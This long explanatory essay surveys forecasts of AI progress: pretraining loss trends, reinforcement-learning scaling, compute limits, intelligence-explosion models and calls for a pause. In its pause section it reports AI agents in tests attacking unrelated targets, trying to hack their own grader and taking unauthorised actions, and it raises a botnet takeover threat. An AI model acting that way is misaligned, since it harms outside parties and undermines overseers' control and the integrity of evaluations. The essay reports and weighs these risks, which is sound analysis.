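Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so the next fall in loss may not bring anything as useful. Pachocki expects more new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7 but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

OpenAI's figures also show that its pretraining stalled for a while. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Then it dropped. Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026.

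The drop may have a less dramatic explanation. The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. That would make much of the fall a one-off catch-up. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out because the test set is small. OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in compute.

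*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes a curve showing that loss at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also falls over time. Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, cautions that loss does not measure a model's gains from reinforcement learning.

The power law could still hold despite all of this. With the 2020 exponent and no floor, going from 0.91 to 0.8 takes about 13 times as much effective compute, although the exponent for OpenAI's test set may be different. The law implies that progress will take more and more compute, but it doesn't predict the level of ability at which progress ends.

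### Human text is finite

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that the public internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of usable human text, 30 times as much. When developers increase model size and training text in proportion, the compute they need grows with the square of the text, so 30 times the text would support about 900 times GPT-4's compute. At the fourfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues report, the largest models would reach that level in about five years. GPT-4 finished pretraining in 2022, so text would become scarce around 2027.

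*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, describes a slow scenario in which good text becomes too hard to find and larger models bring only modest gains. In its fast scenario, developers use video, pay people to write new material and, above all, train on text generated by other models.

Machine-written text is easiest to train on where software can reject the mistakes, for example by running a program or checking a proof. Marketing plans are much harder to filter this way. We can learn little about that kind of text from OpenAI's recent results, because the company took its test set from its own code. The results do suggest that a shortage of text had not stopped pretraining by late 2026.

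### Reinforcement learning gives little information

Ord's best-known argument uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. In one, o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 20% to 80% when it wrote 100 times as much working. In the other, OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, but the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. Ord calculates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that, at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% as that compute increased 10,000-fold.

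He then estimates how much reinforcement learning would have to grow to match the gain from a full GPT generation, or 100 times as much pretraining compute. Other researchers had found that this gain is about the same as the gain from using 1,000 times as much compute to answer each question. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, six instead of three, so it would have to grow a million-fold.

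Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies spent so little on it. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, spending ten times as much on it raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by almost ten. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached equal spending in July 2025. That October, Ord expected that the other leading companies could afford perhaps one more tenfold increase.

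His explanation, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), is that a model gets very little information from each attempt. Late in pretraining, it gets about 3 bits from each token. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, it may write 10,000 tokens and get at most one bit from learning whether it succeeded. Tasks that would take a person hours may need a million tokens. The result is also less informative when it is predictable. If a model already succeeds 99% of the time, the average result carries about 0.08 bits, so training a model to be very reliable is especially inefficient.

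This can't be the whole explanation. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to gain the same information, each tenfold increase in compute would still help as much as it does in pretraining. The returns would be worse only if the information gained per unit of compute kept falling during training, perhaps because the tasks get longer. Ord also acknowledges that developers can give partial credit, and that knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

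The evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is limited too. It comes mostly from one company and one competition, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data "thin". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives Ord some independent support in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought that much more reinforcement learning might produce very fast progress in 2025, but he found progress somewhat faster than before, without any very large jump.

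Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so outsiders still couldn't properly check Ord's estimate in late 2026. But he had combined it with the claim that pretraining had stalled. Pretraining is now improving again, so reinforcement learning could reach the limit he describes without overall AI progress slowing.

Ord also predicts that reinforcement learning will produce depth without breadth. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen, whereas reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills that developers train. He gives the example of Google DeepMind's early game-playing systems, one of which was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. OpenAI's recent gains in mathematics and cybersecurity are compatible with his prediction, because software can check results in both fields. If models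 improved just as quickly at work that is hard to score, that would count against it.

### Longer reasoning costs more every time

A company pays to train a model once, but it pays for the model's written reasoning every time someone asks a question. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. But much of their improvement came from writing about 30 times as much reasoning, which made each answer about 30 times as expensive. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the academic version of his essay, Ord concludes that most future gains from this approach will require still longer reasoning, by factors of ten or more.

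Epoch AI's main reply is that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimated that it falls at least fourfold a year, and at that rate a thirtyfold increase would be offset in two and a half years.

Falling costs make existing abilities affordable but may not do the same for new ones. If the next big improvement takes 100 times as much reasoning, a fourfold annual fall in cost would take more than three years to offset the increase. Progress could be faster if customers will pay much more for better answers, and they might. In the discussion with Ord, one participant argued that a model that can do a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much.

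Many benchmarks ignore cost, so high scores don't settle whether current methods will stall. Ord expected some scores to keep rising simply because testers would let models use more compute. His argument is therefore partly about usefulness, because the best models could keep improving while fewer people can afford enough compute to get the best results from them.

### Chips, memory and power

Even if the methods keep working, companies may be unable to build enough hardware. In an extreme example from Ord, to get a GPT-sized gain from reinforcement learning alone, xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips behind Grok 4 with five data centres the size of the one that holds them, then use five years of the world's electricity to train the model.

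Memory is a separate limit. A model runs quickly and cheaply only if its parameters fit in the fast memory of a group of closely linked chips. A company might therefore have enough compute to train a very large model but not enough suitable hardware to offer it to millions of people.

Money could run out, because spending on hardware would be almost 100 times higher after five years at the 2.5-fold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues report. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a worldwide compute shortage around 2028 as one reason AGI might come later than he expects.

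But a halt in spending growth wouldn't stop progress straight away. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that better algorithms and hardware would still increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years, compared with roughly every year at the recent pace.

That reply assumes that researchers would keep finding better algorithms at the same rate, but the experiments they use to find them also need compute. Alexander worries that algorithmic progress may depend on compute more than he had thought, in which case a hardware shortage would slow that progress too. The shortage he describes had not begun by late 2026, so this remains untested.

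### Which claims have failed

The claim that deep learning had hit a wall in 2022 is wrong if it means that networks would stop becoming more capable. Ord's suggestion in October 2025 that "we may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence" also looks wrong, unless the fall in OpenAI's loss turns out to be an artefact. The slow scenario's prediction that problems taking people more than a few hours would be especially difficult looks wrong too, at least for problems with checkable answers. Pachocki says that after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical questions came one after another.

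The mild slowdown Ord expected in 2026 hasn't appeared either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in METR's tests of public models. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no strong diminishing returns when it investigated Anthropic from the inside. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind that finding.

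The narrower complaint about reliability has held up better. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI handles in the companies' real work are much shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. This supports Marcus's doubts about reliability and Ord's view that benchmarks now reveal less about anything they don't measure. Karpathy's estimate of a decade also remains open, since it runs until October 2035.

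LeCun's statement is harder to test because of the word "just". Developers already combine LLMs with reinforcement learning, software tools and stored notes. If such a system reached AGI, LeCun could reasonably say it had taken more than scaling, and someone who disagreed with him could reasonably say it was still an LLM. The phrase "current approaches" causes the same problem in the AAAI question. To make either claim testable, its supporters would have to name an ability that no LLM-based system will have by a given date.

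Ord's forecast comes closest to this. It will have been wrong if progress doesn't slow appreciably in 2027 or 2028 even though nobody has found a new way to scale.

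## The case for continued acceleration

Ord acknowledged that someone could find a new way to scale. People who expect acceleration think researchers already find one every year or two, and that AI will soon do much of the searching. They argue that existing methods will keep working until about 2028, long enough to produce systems that can take over AI research. Those systems would build better ones, and progress would speed up.

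### Four drivers

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, attributes recent progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and software that lets models act as agents.

80,000 Hours estimates that effective compute for pretraining grows about twelvefold a year, slightly above Genewein and colleagues' figure. At that rate, by around 2028 a company could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. That is the same increase as from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, to GPT-4. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, projected that a model of this size would cost about $10 billion, and the leading companies' AI revenue already exceeds $100 billion a year. 80,000 Hours accepts that pretraining has grown more slowly recently, but thinks this is only because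 companies found better uses for their chips.

Reinforcement learning was the main source of recent gains. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the relevant field can mostly answer and other people can't, even with Google. GPT-4 did slightly better than guessing in 2023. In 2024 o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 70%, about level with the specialists. Where software can check the answers, developers can also train the next model on the last one's correct solutions, so that it can solve harder problems and provide training data for its successor. Elsewhere, one model can grade another's work, because judging a business strategy is easier than inventing one, but this takes more time and computing power. 80,000 Hours also concedes part of Ord's argument, that reinforcement learning now uses most of the training compute and so can no longer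 grow faster than the total.

More computation per answer lets a model work on a problem for longer. GPT-4o could usefully reason for the equivalent of about a minute, and o1 for about an hour. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote over 100 billion tokens on the way to solving one of the Millennium problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A person writing 300 tokens a minute without a break would need more than 600 years to produce that many. Ord objected that someone has to pay for this reasoning every time. The reply is that developers can train a new model to give the same answers immediately, let that model reason at length, and repeat. Google DeepMind used essentially this process to make AlphaZero superhuman at Go within days. However, most office work lacks a measure of success as clear as winning a game of Go.

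An agent is a model inside a program, called scaffolding, that gives it a memory and tools. The model plans an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model revises its plan. Small error rates compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 20-step task only 12% of the time, but at 99% it finishes 82% of the time. Agents can therefore go from useless to useful after a fairly small improvement in per-step accuracy. Something like this seems to have happened with coding agents, which people were mocking at the end of 2025 and many engineers relied on a few months later.

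80,000 Hours expects at least one more driver of progress by 2030, perhaps a way for models to keep learning after training. The evidence is mostly that researchers have found new drivers when they needed them in the past, which is encouraging but has happened only a handful of times.

Even if all of this works, it mainly supports continued progress at something like the present rate. 80,000 Hours itself expects growth in compute and in the number of researchers to slow between about 2028 and 2032. For progress to accelerate after that, AI would have to make up for the slower growth in both.

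### AI that does AI research

Tom Davidson modelled AI acceleration in 2023, when AI could do perhaps 1% of the work of building its successor. According to Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. His guess that investors would take notice of AI around 2034 was much too late.

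One example from that summary shows why the last part could be so fast. In it, 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI exists, the easy discoveries have been made and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But because training a model takes far more computation than running it, a company that ran the finished AGI on a tenth of its training hardware would, on the example's assumptions, have 100 million artificial researchers. Dividing the work among them gives a doubling in about two weeks. Alexander's figure is about a month, and neither figure allows for researchers getting in each other's way.

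Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the current case for acceleration in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They define an "intelligence explosion" as AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years. They estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's present hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

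### When the feedback sustains itself

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress if discoveries also get harder to make. The outcome depends on a quantity that economists call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If A is software efficiency and X is all the research done so far, then:

A ∝ X^r

For A to double, X has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The amount of new research needed therefore also grows by 2^(1/r) from one doubling to the next. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research per day. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work, at twice the speed, so:

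time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Gain in efficiency before progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% more | Never reached |
| 1.0 | The same | Never reached |
| 1.2 | 11% less | About 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 28% less | About 130-fold |

Taken literally, any constant r above 1 implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which no physical process achieves. At an r of 1.2, all the doublings together would take about nine times as long as the first. Genewein and colleagues expect such growth to bend into an S-shape as frictions appear, but say nobody knows when that would happen in AI research.

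The last column shows how much the exact value matters. Progress would be ten times as fast after about seven doublings at 1.9, but only after about twenty at 1.2, and software might run out of room to improve before then. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and his colleague Houlden, assumes that efficiency could still rise between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold once AI has automated the research. The low end of that range is about twenty doublings, which would only just be enough at 1.2.

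### How strong the feedback is

For the estimates in the table, Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared past progress with past research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their paper, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

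Ho and Whitfill call the data weak and the models misspecified, and they mainly recommend running experiments. In the past, the number of researchers and the amount of compute grew together, so it is hard to tell from the record what would happen if research labour multiplied while compute stayed fixed.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden ran a simulation with many possible values for the initial speed-up, for r and for the limits of software. It gave about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. Both studies draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so neither independently confirms the other. One critic on the forum LessWrong objected that half the inputs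 to one important estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess. The percentages are best read as Davidson and Houlden's opinions, worked out consistently.

AI can also speed up research without starting a self-sustaining process. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped increasing. They multiply r by how much research effort rises when AI gets more capable, and by how much more capable AI gets when its algorithms improve. If the product exceeds 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

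Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. Since the first coding agents, each point had added around 9%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, based on what engineers reported about their own productivity, and say that the gain per point has been rising. Their September 2026 calculation is evidence against self-sustaining acceleration at that point, but it does not rule it out soon afterwards.

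### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) presents the feedback argument as a scenario with dates. In its scenario, coding agents speed up research, research produces better models, and better models make better coding agents (Observer, *Revisiting the AGI Timeline*, 2026). AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

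The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. The two can differ because a forecast may give one year the highest probability but still spread more than half the total over later years.

The AI Futures Project later built the AI Futures Model, which simulates the same process with explicit numbers. In the model, AI first automates coding. This stage is complete when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a milestone called the "Automated Coder". AI then automates "research taste", the judgement needed to choose good ideas and experiments. After that, the feedback can produce an intelligence explosion.

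The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating the length of coding tasks AI can do, AI companies' revenue, and "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes the companies' engineers. It favored uplift and gave a simple version of that calculation. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the calculation assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the level for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028.

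The starting value is much less certain than the arithmetic. METR had measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which it considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 would delay Kokotajlo's date by about a year, while starting from 4 would bring it forward by eight months.

After weighing everything, the three authors gave median dates for an Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's 10th and 90th percentile dates were June 2027 and October 2070.

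### The November 2026 update

These forecasts lasted less than three months. In early November, METR estimated that AI progress inside Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

They focused on a "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company has one when it would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. They used several methods to estimate when one would arrive.

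| Method | What it does | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point of capability | Extends the growing effect of each extra point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
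| Davidson's toy model | Assumes that software feedback sustains itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts, like the August ones, assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development.

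Most of the methods agree, but they share much of their evidence. Several rely on Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it, and Davidson's toy model assumes the disputed feedback. However, the methods that only extend recent trends leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they would underestimate progress if the feedback is strong.

The filtered model's forecast should be treated with particular caution. Lifland and colleagues admit that in August even their most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. Filtering his version therefore discards more than 96% of the simulated futures and keeps only those with unusually fast progress. This is a sensible correction if METR's estimate is right, but it keeps the wrong futures if the estimate is too high, and METR said the true overall speed could be as low as 1.3 times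 the old rate. The February date also gets later when the simulations have to match an estimate for May 2026 as well. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

Zvi Mowshowitz largely accepts the direction of the change in forecasts but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and argues that much of the change should have come months earlier, given what the companies were already saying.

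### What the companies say

In January 2025 Amodei expected "powerful capabilities" within two or three years. A year later he said that if the exponential trend continued, AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and in July 2026 that "we are, like, in the singularity now", according to 80,000 Hours.

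Some of the companies' statements are more testable. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a forecast that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged unlikely to come true. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said the industry was six to twelve months from AI doing most software engineering from start to finish, Observer reports. By November, METR's interviews at Anthropic described AI mainly as an assistant to human researchers. The interviews concern research rather than software alone, but they suggest his schedule was optimistic.

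The companies have a financial interest in such statements, because investors pay more for a business that may soon automate most work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing for its stock-market debut when it invited METR in. Anthropic's staff have sometimes claimed more than the company's own figures show. The head of its coding product said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, but the company later reported a share of over 80% for May. (The two may have been counting different things.) Appealing to investors can't be the only motive, though, since Amodei was also calling for the industry to slow down, and researchers with no stake in either company have reached similar conclusions about the direction of progress.

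### Experiments, time and judgement

The most serious objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and a million extra researchers would have to compete for the same chips to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of its products, with the rest going to experiments and other training.

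If thinking and experiments contribute equally, doubling the artificial researchers without adding experiments raises total research by a factof only 2^(1/2), or about 1.4. In the formula, the ratio between successive doubling times then becomes 2^(1/r − 1/2), and the feedback sustains itself only if r is above 2. Even Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate, 1.9, would no longer be enough.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an experiment needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many, and the original formula applies again. This works only if experiments can stay the same size. If researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, experiments must grow as those models do, and the gain disappears. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion would then be impossible.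 Researchers can already predict some results from very small models, but nobody outside the companies knows the limits of this method.

Better algorithms could keep AI advancing quickly even without more chips. Astral Codex Ten, in an argument reproduced in a wiki's entry on *AI 2027*, attributes about half of the growth in AI since 2020 to algorithmic progress. If that progress became ten times as fast and compute stopped growing, the total would still grow about five times as fast. This answers the objection that chip production is slow, but not the one about experiments, because it assumes the tenfold speedup in algorithmic progress.

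Some steps also take time however many researchers there are. Training a leading model can take three months or more, though companies can shorten this by improving an existing model instead of starting again, or by training more efficiently. In August the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model so that software improvements take effect only after a training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

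The objection that current evidence supports best is that AI's judgement isn't good enough yet. If programming is half of an engineer's job and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times as fast, because deciding what to build still takes as long as before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

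Supporters of acceleration expect AI's judgement to improve along with its other abilities. Chan and colleagues note that AI can already predict better than experts, in some situations, which research ideas will work. An automated system has also produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. These are early results on fairly well-defined tasks, and choosing a company's research programme is harder. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

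Progress may therefore come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system with two necessary processes, each using half the compute, where AI can improve only one. If AI reduces that process's compute to almost nothing, total compute falls by about half, and then the gains stop until AI can improve the other process.

AI progress could also accelerate on a narrow set of tasks without approaching AGI. The feedback requires only that AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms, a task in which a program can quickly measure success. Skills that depend on slow or scarce evidence, such as those in biology, might lag far behind. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithmic efficiency could then grow explosively without similar growth in broader, economically valuable abilities.

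## The case for a pause

If AI speeds up its own development, people will have less time to examine each model before it helps build the next. Some researchers and executives, including several who build AI systems, conclude that companies and governments should together slow or stop the work. Their argument depends on five claims.

| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| AI's capabilities are improving faster than the methods for keeping it safe | Partly an observation, partly a forecast |
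| The danger grows once AI builds AI | Forecast |
| A company or country that stops alone achieves little | Forecast about how rivals would behave |
| Extra time would make AI much safer | Forecast |
| The added safety is worth the delay in AI's benefits | Value judgement |

### The forecasts and the value judgement

In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the former chatbot maker. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small. But Amodei, writing in September 2026, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

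The UK's AI Security Institute also counted 19 unauthorised actions by AI models in late July, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 test runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. These incidents show that developers can't yet fully control their models. Showing that safety is falling further behind would require comparable tests on successive generations of models.

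The danger could grow once AI builds AI, because a flawed model would help to train and check its successor while people inspected less and less of the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic fears rare cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could become more frequent and less understood. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and think companies are not on track to align it. If a shortage of experiments or good judgement slows the cycle of AI building AI, people will have more time to find such flaws.

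Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Anthropic, however, said in June 2026 that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company that means this needs proof that its rivals have stopped, but not the penalty that would be needed to keep a company in a true prisoner's dilemma from racing. Anthropic accepts that one company could pause immediately, but argues that this would mostly change who was in the lead.

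A pause also has to be useful. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to slow down made little sense because the models of that time couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He may be right, but he is predicting the results of research that nobody has done yet.

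Even people who agree on all of this could disagree about whether the delay is worth it. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If it could prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a year's delay would result in 30 million preventable deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives on average if it cut the probability of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. This counts only people alive today, and anyone who also gives weight to future generations would accept a year's delay for a smaller reduction.

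The case for a pause depends heavily on how large the risk is. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there is a 0% chance* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Huang's figure of zero is for the world ending by 2030, so the two estimates cover different periods and could both be right. But if the risk is zero, a pause to prevent extinction has only downsides.

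Some supporters also object to who is making the decision. The first big open letter said that choices of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Someone with that view could want a pause even if they would accept the same risk had someone else made the decision.

### From a six-month halt to a speed limit

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, organised the public appeals of 2023 and 2025. In 2026 the most prominent demands came from inside the AI companies and were more modest than those appeals.

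| Date | Who made the demand | What they asked for | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 31,810 signatories of an open letter | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Temporary halt |
| October 2025 | At least 71,390 signatories of a statement | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Conditional ban |
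| July 2026 | 1,134 employees of AI companies, later 1,224 | US support for an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace | Preparation for slowing |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei | Outside evaluators in every leading company, and agreed limits on the speed of progress | Slowing |
| November 2026 | Dario Amodei | A law with compulsory waiting periods and a power to block training | Slowing, with a conditional stop |

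The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, called for the pause to be public, verifiable and universal among the main developers. If the companies didn't agree quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is a very high standard to reach in six months, although the letter did ask for "at least" that long. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that other AI research and existing products could continue.

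No pause followed. When the six months ended, the institute promoted regulation instead, in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets no time limit on the ban, which would last until both conditions were met. Its signatories included eight Nobel laureates and people who rarely agree on politics, such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, according to the Future of Life Institute. The number of signatures is unclear, because the statement's own site gives 71,390, including 5,000 from another petition, while the institute's list of open letters gives 134,015.

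A company could build AGI that matched the median human and still comply with the ban's wording. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought no reasonable version of the ban would have much effect on development for the next few years. He read it as ruling out any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. If AI able to take over AI research arrives in 2027, training it could be such a step, and the ban would affect development much sooner than he expected.

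The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026 asked for much less, but they worked for the companies that would have to slow down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of the original 1,134 signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown and did not ask for an immediate one. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

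The employees wanted government to act. But in a statement the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development.

Amodei's September essay was the first of these demands from the head of a leading AI company writing on his own behalf. He proposed that independent evaluators get the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him, but Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook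 India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model from customers would do little to reduce the danger of AI building AI, because the company could still use the model for research.

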